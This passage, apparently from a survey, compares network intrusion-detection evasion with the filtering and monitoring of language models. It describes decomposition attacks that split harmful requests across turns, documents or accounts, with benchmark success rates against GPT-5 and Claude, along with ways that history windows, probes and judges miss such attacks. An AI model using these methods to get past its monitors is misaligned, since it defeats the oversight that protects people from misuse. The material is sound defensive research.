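The monitor is also vulnerable after it restarts. Two computers agree on their initial sequence numbers in an exchange called a handshake, and a monitor that starts later has missed it. The monitor can ignore every connection whose handshake it missed, but then connections that were already open go unwatched. Or it can infer the numbers from the data that passes, but then an attacker can send forged data first so that it infers the wrong ones. Handley and colleagues point out that restarts are routine, for instance to load a new configuration or recover leaked memory. An attacker can hold a connection open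 until one happens.

Storing all this takes a lot of memory even when nobody is trying to exhaust it. By 2006 many vendors advertised support for up to a million simultaneous connections. Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, put the minimum at 128 bits per connection, or 128 megabits for a million connections, and thought that real products probably needed ten times as much, which meant several external memory chips.

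### Detection without full reassembly

Varghese and colleagues wanted to avoid reassembling millions of innocent connections to catch a few malicious ones. Their method, Split-Detect, sends most traffic through a fast path that does no reassembly and diverts suspicious connections to a slow path that reassembles them. It cuts a signature of L bytes into K equal pieces of p = L/K bytes, and the fast path searches every packet for every piece.

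An attacker who wants to get past this search must never put a whole piece in one packet. A packet can then hold at most the last p − 1 bytes of one piece and the first p − 1 bytes of the next, which makes

2p − 2 bytes.

The paper's example splits the 16-character signature "ATTACK SIGNATURE" into four pieces. Packets carrying the middle of the signature can hold at most six bytes each, so the attacker has to send a run of very small packets.

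Innocent connections also contain small packets, so the fast path starts a count at a connection's first small packet and raises it for a later one only if that packet follows within the length of a signature or if packets arrived out of order in between. It diverts the connection to the slow path when the count reaches K − 1 or when any piece of a signature appears. It also copies each small packet to the slow path, which may need it later. Several early versions of the method had flaws, so the researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the final version catches every split signature.

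They then simulated the method on recorded traffic. On one fast internet link, with 40-byte signatures, they found:

| Number of pieces | Bytes per piece | Connections the fast path remembers | Packets sent to the slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 5 | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.7% | 3.4% |

If the slow path handles about a tenth of the traffic, it can run at a tenth of the speed. With a 30-byte signature in five pieces, the fast path had to track about 5% of connections at a large company but 21% at a research laboratory. Tracking 5% of a million connections, at about 150 bits each, takes 7.5 megabits, which fits on a single chip and is roughly a seventeenth of the 128-megabit minimum.

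The table probably overstates how well short pieces perform. The simulation contained no actual signatures, so it left out connections that the fast path would divert because they happened to contain a piece. Varghese and colleagues warn, for example, against using "HELO" as a piece, because every ordinary email connection of the time began with it.

The method also depends on three conditions. First, receiving computers must reset any connection that delivers conflicting versions of the same bytes. Otherwise, an attacker could use overlaps to send large packets that each contribute only one byte of the signature. Second, the slow path must be allowed to raise an alarm when the first and last pieces are missing. Third, the signatures must be exact strings or patterns of fixed length. The researchers conceded that the changes might be a barrier to adoption.

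### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A user can spread a request to a language model over several turns. A third party can spread an instruction over several documents or tool results that the application later puts in the same context window. An agent's memory can hold notes from different weeks that each passed the filter separately. In all three cases, the model receives the pieces together, much as a server does with packets. But a person can also split a request across several sessions or accounts and combine the answers elsewhere, so that no single run of the model has all the pieces.

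Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter that judges texts one by one can stop this last kind of splitting. A complex text w consists of simpler expressions and a structure S that combines them:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

A filter enforces a set P of permitted texts, and every piece eᵢ may belong to P even though the whole text w does not. For example, a malicious program may consist entirely of ordinary functions. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters, and a model that may not output letters is useless. The paper concludes that model providers should treat filtering as a security problem and borrow tools such as access control and user monitoring.

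Glukhov and colleagues themselves offer one reply to this argument, which is that the user has to know S. Someone who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters must already have the text, and so gains nothing from the letters. The attacker's gain therefore depends on whether the task's difficulty lies in the parts or in putting them together. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), tries to measure how much forbidden information an attacker gains over several answers. It proposes a bound on the expected amount as a condition for a safe defence, but the guarantee covers only attackers who can ask a limited number of questions.

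Splitting a question into parts can make an attack much more successful. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and a small open model usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1% of the time. When the small model split the questions into parts, put those to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak the researchers tried. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting the questions raised the figure from 3% to 42%, slightly below the best jailbreak. Some of the right answers were guesses, and 50 questions is a small sample. But the small model did badly alone, so much of the gain on GPT-5 probably came from GPT-5's answers to the parts.

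Brown and colleagues also describe a real case of fraudulent job applications. The applicants asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest people do. Brown and colleagues conclude that a defender has to consider a user's requests together.

### Filters that judge the whole exchange

The obvious remedy is to give the filter the conversation so far instead of only the latest message. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful task into three to 13 requests. In others, a tool result contained an injected instruction. The monitors were language models that scored how suspicious each step was, and they could read the agent's replies and actions as well as its inputs.

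The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, at settings that flagged at most 10% of benign transcripts. "On time" means the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completed the attacker's goal.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks flagged | Flagged on time | Injections flagged | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
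| Current message | Agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation | Intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| Whole conversation | Agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |

With the whole conversation, a monitor that judged the agent's actions missed 6% of the split tasks instead of 22%, and almost none of the injections. The monitor that judged the overall intent did slightly better on split tasks but no better than chance on injections. The benign transcripts in the injection test also contained injected instructions, which the agent had ignored. The intent monitor flagged at least 63% of these transcripts because it couldn't distinguish injections that had worked from ones that had failed. For an input filter, many of those flags would be correct, since its job is to find injected text whether or not the agent follows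 it.

Monitors' timing was poor on split tasks, mostly because they flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag stops the attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparations will also interrupt people with no harmful goal. Monitors had similar trouble with refusals, and most flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step.

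A single model wrote all the transcripts, and the attacks did not adapt to the monitors, so real attackers would probably evade the monitors more often. Some evidence suggests that giving monitors more history is not enough by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a shared code base. Monitors that only received more history missed it, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

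### Splitting across accounts

A conversation has clear limits, but when an attacker uses several accounts, the service has to work out which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the service cannot always tell from the requests alone. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. They could belong to three strangers or to one person who combines the answers. The service receives the same requests in both cases, so any rule it applies will make the same decisions.

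If the service can't tell an attacker's request from an ordinary one for the same function, it can stop attacks only by also blocking ordinary users. For an attacker who gets one attempt, Sun and colleagues show that the lowest achievable success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of ordinary requests blocked and D is the number that the service would have to block to stop every attack. In their data, with 11,393 ordinary requests, D was 1,998, or 17.5%. Blocking 1% of them would still leave the attacker with a success rate of about 94%.

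They then tested defences on 91 programming tasks that models refuse, with limits of 1% on blocked requests for the same functions and 0.5% on blocked unrelated requests. The main results for a single attempt were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary requests for the same functions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical defence within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact record of what each request provides, pooled over all users | 0% | 22.3% |
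| The same record, kept separately for each visible identity | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight practical defences distinguished relevant requests from unrelated ones very well, so recognising what a request provides was not the main difficulty. But even a perfect record fails if the service keeps it for the wrong group of requests.

Defences work better when ordinary users return under recognisable identities. If all requests for a function come from a stable group of known users, a service can treat newcomers with suspicion. In the most favourable case, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of ordinary requests. But when attackers could try again, and the service blocked the same share of ordinary requests, their success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with 16.

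These figures describe a hard case, in which new identities cost the attacker nothing. The researchers built the traffic themselves because public data do not show who combines answers. The proof leaves out the evidence or leverage that a service gains by verifying its users, charging them or limiting their requests. The earlier studies that report success with monitoring over time mostly assume that the monitor has the relevant history, and the proof doesn't contradict them.

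### Which parts belong together

A monitor should check the input as the receiver will assemble it, and this rule applies directly to documents, tool results and memory. The application builds the context window, so a developer can run the filter on the finished window as well as on each part. Checking the whole window takes more compute. A filter that rereads a 50-message conversation after every message processes 1,275 messages instead of 50, unless it can reuse earlier work.

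The point about matching time-outs applies here too. If a filter keeps the last ten messages and the model keeps 100, an attacker can do what the Sneakers attack does and let the conversation run on until the filter has dropped messages that the model still has. An agent's memory may last for months, so checking only the current session leaves a similar gap. Notes that entered the memory before the developer installed or updated the filter pose a similar problem to connections already under way when a monitor restarts. The notes are easier to deal with, because they are still in storage and the developer can scan them with the current filter.

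Network reassembly does not carry over to messages sent to a language model. A packet's IP and TCP headers identify its connection by two addresses and two port numbers, and the TCP header gives the exact position of its data in the stream. A monitor may apply the wrong policy to overlapping segments, but it can nearly always tell whether two segments belong to the same connection. Messages have an order and usually an account name, but nothing marks the third request on Monday and the first on Thursday as parts of one plan. Split-Detect has no close equivalent either, because it relies on each piece of a signature being a recognisable string, and one part of a harmful task may be identical to an honest request.

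A filter for language models therefore has to infer from meaning, timing and identity which requests belong together. Grouping too few can make it miss an attack, while grouping too many can make it mistake harmless questions from unrelated users for a coordinated attack.

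## Removing ambiguity before the input is judged

A monitor that has collected all the pieces of an input may still be unable to determine how the receiver will interpret them. In 2001, Handley and colleagues compared four remedies: rewriting the traffic so that only one interpretation is left, configuring the monitor with details of how each receiver behaves, having the monitor follow every possible interpretation, and moving detection onto the receiver itself. They favoured rewriting, but all four have counterparts in language model systems.

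### Rewriting network traffic

Handley and colleagues called their device a traffic normaliser. It sits between the internet and a site's own network, so the monitor and the servers receive only what it has passed on. If an attacker sends "nice" and then "root" for the same place in a stream, the normaliser stores the first version and writes it over any later version. The server and the monitor then both receive "nice", whichever version the server would have kept.

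The researchers went through each field in the packet headers to find out what needed rewriting. They asked what values the field could take, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normaliser could do about it and what legitimate uses that would disrupt. They decided to normalise everything they knew how to normalise, even where they knew of no attack, because they might have overlooked one. They listed 73 normalisations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP and 11 for two other protocols. Their program, norm, performed 54 of them.

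Many of these deal with malformed packets, which a normaliser can discard or correct without hurting anyone. Others change packets that are perfectly legal:

| What the normaliser does | Ambiguity it removes | Legitimate use that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassembles fragments before forwarding them | Which of two overlapping fragments the server keeps | None, though it takes memory |
| Raises a low time to live | Whether the packet reaches the server | The diagnostic tool traceroute |
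| Clears the "don't fragment" flag | Whether a router drops the packet as too large | Finding the largest packet that a path can carry |
| Removes IP options | How the server and the routers treat the packet | Some diagnosis of faulty connections |
| Removes the option for large TCP windows | Which data the server will accept, if the normaliser has restarted and lost its records | Fast connections over long distances |

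Traceroute maps a route by sending packets with a short time to live. Each one expires at a router a little further along, and that router sends back a reply. If a normaliser raises the time to live, the packets no longer expire inside the site and the map is wrong. The time to live also stops packets from circling forever when routers misdirect them, and a normaliser that raised it inside such a loop would remove that protection. Handley and colleagues thought people tended to undervalue functions like these and give them up for short-term convenience. They let each site choose which normalisations to switch on.

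Speed was less of a problem. On a PC that cost under $1,000, norm processed 101,000 packets a second from a recording of ordinary traffic, compared with 727,000 when it only copied them. The test moved packets within the computer's memory, so it left out the work of receiving and sending them. The researchers estimated that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit-per-second link in both directions.

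In the recording of 100,000 packets, norm made 112,308 changes, most of which raised a time-to-live value or cleared a flag. A normaliser can't identify an attacker's packets in advance, so it rewrites packets from all senders.

### Rewriting text

The same text can also be written in several ways. In Unicode, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The standard defines normal forms that replace such variants with one version. The milder forms only unify sequences that Unicode defines as the same character, and a reader sees no difference. The stronger ones, called compatibility forms, also turn circled or full-width letters into plain ones.

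In the tokenizer experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, the one model whose tokenizer converted text to a Unicode compatibility form handled styled text far better than the others. But this conversion also turns "x²" into "x2", which changes the formula. It doesn't merge letters that look alike but belong to different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", and a filter that did would corrupt ordinary Russian.

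Unicode also contains invisible characters, which can break up a string that a rule is looking for. Removing them prevents this, but it can also damage Persian text, which uses one to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji, which consist of simpler emoji linked by another. The programming language Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so a normaliser that reduces every run of spaces to one can change what a program does or stop it from running. These problems would mostly affect people who write in languages other than English or paste in code or mathematics.

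Decoding is harder to do without damaging the input. Programmers often paste in files that contain an encoded image or key, and decoding it in place makes the file useless. The filter may also have to decode several times, because one encoding can contain another.

A developer can instead flag encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan do this by counting characters per token, and their method needs only about three tokens to recognise an encoded passage. For prompts that mix ordinary and encoded text, they propose sliding a short window, for example five tokens long, along the prompt and applying the characters-per-token threshold at each position. They compared this method with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded from ordinary text.

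The sliding window is attractive because a long harmless passage can't hide a short encoded one. But a long prompt contains thousands of windows, and a serial number or a line of dense code might trigger a false alarm in one of them. Network monitors have the same problem because, as Handley and colleagues point out, real traffic always includes a lot of strange but harmless material.

A filter that normalises text also has to pass the normalised version to the model. Developers can easily get this wrong by having the filter normalise and check a copy, then forward the original. The model then receives a different text from the one the filter checked, which is the mismatch that normalisation should have removed. A network normaliser avoids this problem because the server never receives the original packets. Developers who don't want to alter what their users wrote can still normalise a copy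 for the filter, which will probably catch more attacks that way, but some of the ambiguity will remain.

### Learning how the receiver behaves

Even a normaliser sometimes has to check what the receiver did. A reset message tells a server to close a connection at once, but the message may get lost, or the server may reject it. So norm follows each reset with a small packet that the server should answer. The server replies with another reset if the connection has closed and an ordinary acknowledgement if it is still open, so norm deletes its record of the connection only after receiving that second reset.

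A monitor could also learn in advance how every receiver on the network behaves. Handley and colleagues doubted that this was practical at a large site, because the monitor would need a catalogue of all the software in use and a working model of each version. Two years later, a technique called Active Mapping automated much of the work. It sends test packets to the computers on a network and records each one's position and how it handles ambiguous packets. The monitor then uses these profiles to resolve ambiguities. This leaves the traffic unaltered, so traceroute and similar tools continue to work. A trial on about 6,700 computers showed that operating systems differed widely.

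Snort and Suricata use a simpler version of this idea. An administrator assigns a reassembly policy, such as "linux" or "windows", to each address, and the monitor resolves overlaps the way that operating system does. Both products took their policies from tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. Zeek, formerly Bro, uses a single policy for all computers and can raise an alert when overlapping pieces contain different data.

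Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, checked how well these policies had aged. Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways. The researchers tried all nine on recent versions of Windows, Linux, SunOS and the BSD systems, and then on the three monitors. Where a monitor allowed it, they set the policy that matched the system. With four families of systems, this gives 36 comparisons for each protocol:

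| Protocol | Monitor | Comparisons with different results | Systems open to evasion | Systems open to insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | Snort | 11% | None | Windows, Linux |
| IPv4 | Suricata | 22% | BSD | All four |
| IPv4 | Zeek | 25% | BSD | All four |
| IPv6 | Snort | 17% | None | Windows, Linux, BSD |
| IPv6 | Suricata | 25% | None | All four |
| IPv6 | Zeek | 78% | All four | All four |
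| TCP | Snort | 3% | SunOS | SunOS |
| TCP | Suricata | 3% | SunOS | SunOS |
| TCP | Zeek | 31% | Linux, SunOS, BSD | Linux, SunOS, BSD |

(IPv4 and IPv6 are the two versions of IP in use. Evasion and insertion have their narrow senses here.)

The percentages understate the danger a little, since an attacker needs only one overlap that the two machines resolve differently. Snort did best by that measure, because none of the nine overlaps in IP fragments could hide an attack from it on any system tested. Suricata resisted evasion over IPv6, and on TCP it matched every system except SunOS. Zeek's single policy fully matched only Windows, and only on TCP.

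TCP policies had barely changed since 2007, which explains why the old rules still worked so well for TCP. With IPv4, by contrast, Windows and Linux used to reassemble overlapping fragments and now often ignore them. A monitor that still reassembles them accepts text that the server threw away, which is called insertion. The IPv4 and TCP standards have never specified which version of overlapping data to keep. The IPv6 standard has banned overlapping fragments since 2017, but the systems tested still reassembled some of them.

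Keeping the policies up to date is laborious. Someone has to retest the operating systems, correct the monitor's rules and maintain the list of which address runs which system. A large organisation may have hundreds of computers, and their addresses may change or be shared. Aubard and colleagues recommend that operating system makers agree on one policy, so that the ambiguity slowly disappears as people upgrade.

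A second study suggests that even an up-to-date policy would not be enough. For *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Aubard, Mazel and colleagues built PYROLYSE, a testing tool that generates every possible arrangement of two or three pieces and varies what comes before and after them. They used it on operating systems, network monitors, and the network software in small devices and network cards. They found 15 different behaviours among 18 implementations of IPv4, 14 among 20 of IPv6, and 14 among 23 of TCP.

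Snort and Suricata handle three overlapping pieces of data by repeatedly applying their rules for two. In one set of TCP tests, both monitors matched Debian 12, a version of Linux, on every pair. But of the 409 arrangements of three pieces, Suricata got 21 wrong and Snort 15. Both also matched OpenBSD on every pair, but Suricata got 30 of the triples wrong and Snort 42. Only Snort's policy for Windows got every pair and every triple right.

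This is partly because operating systems do things that a test with two segments doesn't reveal. Suppose segment A has arrived, followed by B, which begins where A ends. Then C arrives, which begins at the same byte as B but is longer. Linux keeps the new data when two segments begin at the same byte, so a monitor using the rule for pairs predicts that C will replace B. But Linux may already have merged A and B to save memory. The merged segment begins before C and overlaps it, and in that case Linux keeps the old data. B's data therefore stays, and the monitor's prediction is wrong even though each of its rules is correct.

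Aubard and colleagues then wrote algorithms that imitate such side effects. The algorithms reproduced the behaviour of 25 of the 61 implementations, counting each protocol separately. For the rest, the researchers could not predict how an implementation handles three overlapping pieces from how it handles two. They recommend that monitors keep the rules for pairs and raise an alarm whenever more than two pieces overlap.

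### Matching a filter to one model

The counterpart for a language model is a filter that a developer matches to one version of one model. Even after matching the tokenizer and the context window, the developer has to test the filter and the model together to find inputs that the filter passes and the model acts on. Those results go out of date when the model changes, much as the 2005 policies did.

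Between versions 8 and 9, Debian changed how it handled some TCP triples but not how it handled pairs. An administrator who retested only pairs would have concluded that nothing had changed. Retests of a new model version could easily mislead in the same way. If each test prompt contains only one disguise, the tests may show no difference even though the new model has become better at reading two disguises combined.

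Making a filter interpret input the same way as the system receiving it will probably work less well for text than for packets. A researcher can test all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap, but not every way of wording an instruction.

### Following every reading

A monitor that doesn't know how the receiver will read some traffic can split its analysis to follow both readings, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. This fails on the earlier example of "root" and "nice", where every ambiguous packet doubles the number of readings, but it works well when the uncertainty is about a fixed setting. In Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a distant computer, some systems erase a letter when the user presses Backspace and others when the user presses Delete. The monitor can follow two versions of the login, one for each key, and one of them will be right however many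 packets arrive.

Following every possible reading also works in a case that no normaliser can fix. TCP lets a sender mark a byte as urgent, and some applications take that byte out of the stream. If someone sends "robot" with the "b" marked, the application receives either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting that the normaliser can't see. Both are legitimate, so there is nothing to correct. But applications normally keep the same setting for a whole connection, so a monitor can follow the two readings without their number multiplying.

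If k settings are unknown and each has two possible values, the monitor has to follow at most 2ᵏ interpretations of the traffic, and an attacker can't raise that number by sending more packets.

Some text filters already do something similar. The filter for outside tools, for example, searches four versions of each input. This is practical because the number of versions is fixed. If each of ten passages could be either plain or encoded, the filter would have to check 1,024 combinations. In practice it could usually check the passages separately, but then it might miss an instruction that spans several of them.

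Every extra reading is also another opportunity for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless texts and checks k versions of each, and if its errors on the versions are independent, it will flag

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of harmless inputs. With p at 1% and four versions, that is 3.9%. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the versions of a plain English sentence may be identical, so the real increase is probably smaller.

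### Watching from inside the receiver

Host-based detection avoids the guessing because software on the server can observe how the server interpreted the packets. Handley and colleagues set it aside because it gives up the main advantage of network monitoring, that a few monitors can cover a whole site. An administrator would instead have to install and maintain the software on every machine.

For language models, the counterpart is an activation probe. As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Because its input comes from the model, the probe also shares the model's tokenizer and context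 window.

The objection about installation mostly doesn't apply to language models. A company that runs one model for millions of people can cover all of them by attaching a probe to that model. A developer who uses the model through an API usually can't attach a probe, because the provider doesn't share the activations.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for cyberattacks. The work led to probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The simplest kind gives each token a score and takes the average,

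s = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ holds the activations for token j, n is the number of tokens and w is a list of weights set in training. The probe flags the text if s is above a threshold.

Averaging works poorly on long texts. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a 20-token request in a text that long contributes about 0.002% of the average. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A probe that used the highest running score instead missed 2%, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, presumably because almost any very long text contains a suspicious stretch.

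The probe that the researchers selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and takes the highest average. The table compares it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The probes read the activations of the same model, so the judge was in effect a second copy of the guarded model.

| Result | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
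|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
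| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judge. It missed fewer known jailbreaks and fewer attacks in long prompts, but it flagged more harmless long prompts. It also missed about twice as many attacks that unfolded over several turns or that another model had reworded. On a combined measure that gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, its error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the judge. The paper's text says that one of the other probes beat all the language models, but in its results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower errors than that probe. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

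Kramár and colleagues got their best results by having the probe decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also cite a 2025 finding by Youstra and colleagues that probes were a stronger defence than language models against attacks written in cipher. One would hope for this result from a detector inside the receiver, because if the guarded model can decode a text, its activations may reflect the contents even when a separate filter can't read them.

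Kramár and colleagues credit Anthropic researchers with the running average and with an earlier system that passed doubtful cases from a probe to a language model. They report that a 2026 study by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic used activations from every layer of the model, while Google's probes use those from a single layer near the middle. Google has not yet tested the two designs against each other.

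Google's results are also limited to one kind of misuse and to the model's inputs, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A probe trained on long prompts did slightly better overall than the selected one, but training it cost 22 times as much. A probe also depends on the activations of one model, so a new version of the model will generally need a new probe.

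Host-based detection software can read the finished request byte for byte. A probe instead reads the model's activations, which nobody fully understands, so it has to be trained on examples to recognize the patterns that go with an attack. Using a probe removes the uncertainty about what text the model received, but the probe can still only estimate what that text means.

### Where a standard form exists

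Some defences try to normalise the wording itself. In paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the input before it reaches the guarded model. This can destroy an attack that depends on an exact sequence of characters. Retokenisation splits the same text into different, usually smaller, tokens, which disrupts attacks tuned to particular tokens.

Paraphrasing and retokenisation also disturb ordinary text. A paraphrase may drop a condition from a contract or rename a variable in a program, and it hides the original wording from the model when someone wants help with the wording of a letter. Retokenisation keeps every character but splits the text into less familiar tokens, and as with typing errors, the harm may be greater in languages other than English. The model that writes the paraphrase must also process the attack, so the attack can work on that model too.

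Handley and colleagues checked norm by running its output through the program a second time and making sure that nothing changed. In symbols, a normaliser N should satisfy

N(N(x)) = N(x).

Normalizing text to the same Unicode form a second time changes nothing, and the standard specifies which sequences must end up the same. Paraphrasing a text again will probably change the wording again, and there is no official list of texts that mean the same to a given model to check the result against.

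People have defined a standard form for text encodings, so a developer can normalise text to that form before both the filter and the model read it. This stops the two from interpreting text differently because of its encoding, though it loses details that some users' writing depends on. One may still treat the normalised paragraph as an instruction when the other does not, because meaning has no standard form.

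## Rules that match known attacks

After a monitor has assembled and interpreted the traffic, it must decide whether the result is an attack. The oldest method uses rules that search for text found in earlier attacks. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) found analysts still working through alerts from such rules two decades after industry reports from around 2000 predicted the end of the method.

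### The parts of a rule

In their tests of overlapping data, Aubard and colleagues used a harmless rule that works in both Snort and Suricata. It raises an alert when the reassembled data contains a test pattern:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | Raise an alarm if every condition below holds |
| `icmp` | Look only at ICMP, the protocol behind the diagnostic tool ping |
| `[192.168.0.1] any` | The packet must come from this address; any port will do |
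| `-> any any` | The packet may be going to any address and port |
| `msg: "AABBCCDD detected"` | Text for the analyst who receives the alert |
| `content: "AABBCCDD"` | The string to find in the payload |
| `sid:1` | The rule's identifying number |
| `rev:7` | The rule's version number |

The first four fields are the header, and the rest are options. Of the options in this rule, only `content` affects what the monitor detects. An analyst who gets a puzzling alert can read the rule to find out exactly why it matched.

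Snort began as a free program for small networks, when commercial systems cost thousands of dollars and sometimes hundreds of thousands. *Snort* (Roesch, 1999) describes a download of about 100 kilobytes and a rule language with 14 kinds of option. One of its example rules searches for the phf request, but Snort could not yet reassemble TCP streams, so it would have missed a request split across packets.

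Snort's main attraction was that users could write rules for new attacks quickly. To write a rule, an analyst ran the new exploit on a test network, recorded the traffic and picked out a string that seemed unique to it. When someone published an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft's web server, Snort users had rules for it within a few hours. Roesch suggested using Snort to detect new attacks until commercial vendors released their own rules for them.

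### How the rule sets grew

Vermeer and colleagues studied a security company that monitored hundreds of networks with its own rule set and three commercial ones. The four sets included about 130,000 rules in total between 2008 and 2021. The company's own set grew from 20 rules to 2,065, and the largest commercial set ended with 53,000. The sets had almost no overlap, which is one reason to buy several.

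The rules produced more than 62 million alerts, and 0.5% of the rules accounted for over 80% of them. About 85% of the rules never raised an alert. Fewer than that were probably useless, because the alert records stop in 2018 and many of the rules are newer. Still, Vermeer and colleagues think the many rules that never raised an alert help explain how the rule sets could grow so much without overwhelming the analysts.

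The analysts considered only 1.2% of the alerts worth a closer look. They grouped these into about 150,000 incidents, of which 16% were false positives and 9% posed a significant risk to the customer.

### Rules tied to an exploit

An exploit is an input that triggers a flaw in a program, and one flaw can have many exploits. A rule copied from one recorded exploit may contain details that the others lack. Roesch warned that a rule searching only one part of a packet might miss an exploit moved to another part.

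*Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, 2005) examined this problem in two Snort rules for a flaw in the Apache web server. Apache can receive a request in chunks, each preceded by its size, and some versions mishandled very large sizes, which let an attacker run code. One rule searched for a sequence of bytes from a published exploit, and the other for the padding in a second exploit. Neither checked the size of a chunk. The researchers made a trivial change to the padding that did not affect Apache, and the second rule no longer matched. A separate part of Snort did check the size, but the researchers evaded that check too.

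Let A be the set of all inputs that carry out an attack and S the set that a rule matches. Then

missed attacks are in A but not in S;

false alarms are in S but not in A.

A rule writer who has missed a variant can broaden the rule, but this enlarges S and tends to make the rule match harmless traffic too. Mutz and colleagues found an example in RealSecure, one of the products that Ptacek and Newsham had tested in 1998. Its rule for a flaw in time-keeping software matched any packet above a certain length sent to the software's port, so even a packet full of zeros set it off. An attacker can use such a rule to flood analysts with false alarms.

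When a rule raises too many alarms, its maintainers narrow it again. Vermeer and colleagues sampled 50 updates to the company's own rules and found that 36% made a rule more specific and 10% made it more general. In the official Snort set, the figures were 30% and 24%. Every sampled update to the two sets from the vendor Emerging Threats reflected new intelligence, such as a change in the web addresses that malware used.

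Analysts see false alarms every day but may never learn about an attack that a rule missed, so they probably narrow rules more often than they broaden them. In interviews with 17 professionals, *Alert Alchemy* found that false positives and rule specificity were among the main factors in how security teams manage rules. Yet *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), which compared useful rules with noisy ones at a commercial security centre, reported that there were no practical guidelines for designing good rules.

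### Describing the flaw instead

Writing rules about the flaw itself avoided this cycle. *Shield* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2004) proposed filters that each covered every exploit of a single vulnerability. (It is unrelated to the 2026 defence of the same name.) The filter ran on the vulnerable computer and inspected messages just before the application received them.

Their simplest example is the Slammer worm, a program that spread by itself from one database server to the next. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000, which copied a message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. The filter drops messages to the relevant port if they are too long to fit in that memory.

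An attacker can rewrite all of the worm's code, but the message must still be too long for the memory that holds it in order to cause an overflow. The flaw is a fixed property of the program, so every exploit of it must meet this condition, including exploits that nobody has written yet. RealSecure's rule for time-keeping software also checked length, but it flagged harmless packets because length alone did not determine whether a packet exploited the flaw in that software.

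Other flaws become reachable only after a certain series of messages. For each of these, the filter uses stateful protocol analysis limited to that flaw. It follows the conversation until the program is in the vulnerable state, then checks the next message.

The researchers wanted such filters because administrators often delayed installing patches for fear of disrupting a service or breaking other software. A filter is easier to test than a patch, since one can replay ordinary traffic and check whether it gets through. The Slammer filter passed all 36 messages in the vendor's test suite, but this was an easy case because the protocol has only 12 types of message.

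How many flaws suit this approach? The researchers sorted Microsoft's 49 security bulletins from 2003:

| Kind of flaw | Bulletins | Can a filter block its exploits? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker must already be on the computer | 6 | No |
| User must do something, such as visit a website | 24 | Usually hard |
| Server writes past the end of its memory | 12 | Easy |
| Website passes on an attacker's script | 3 | Hard |
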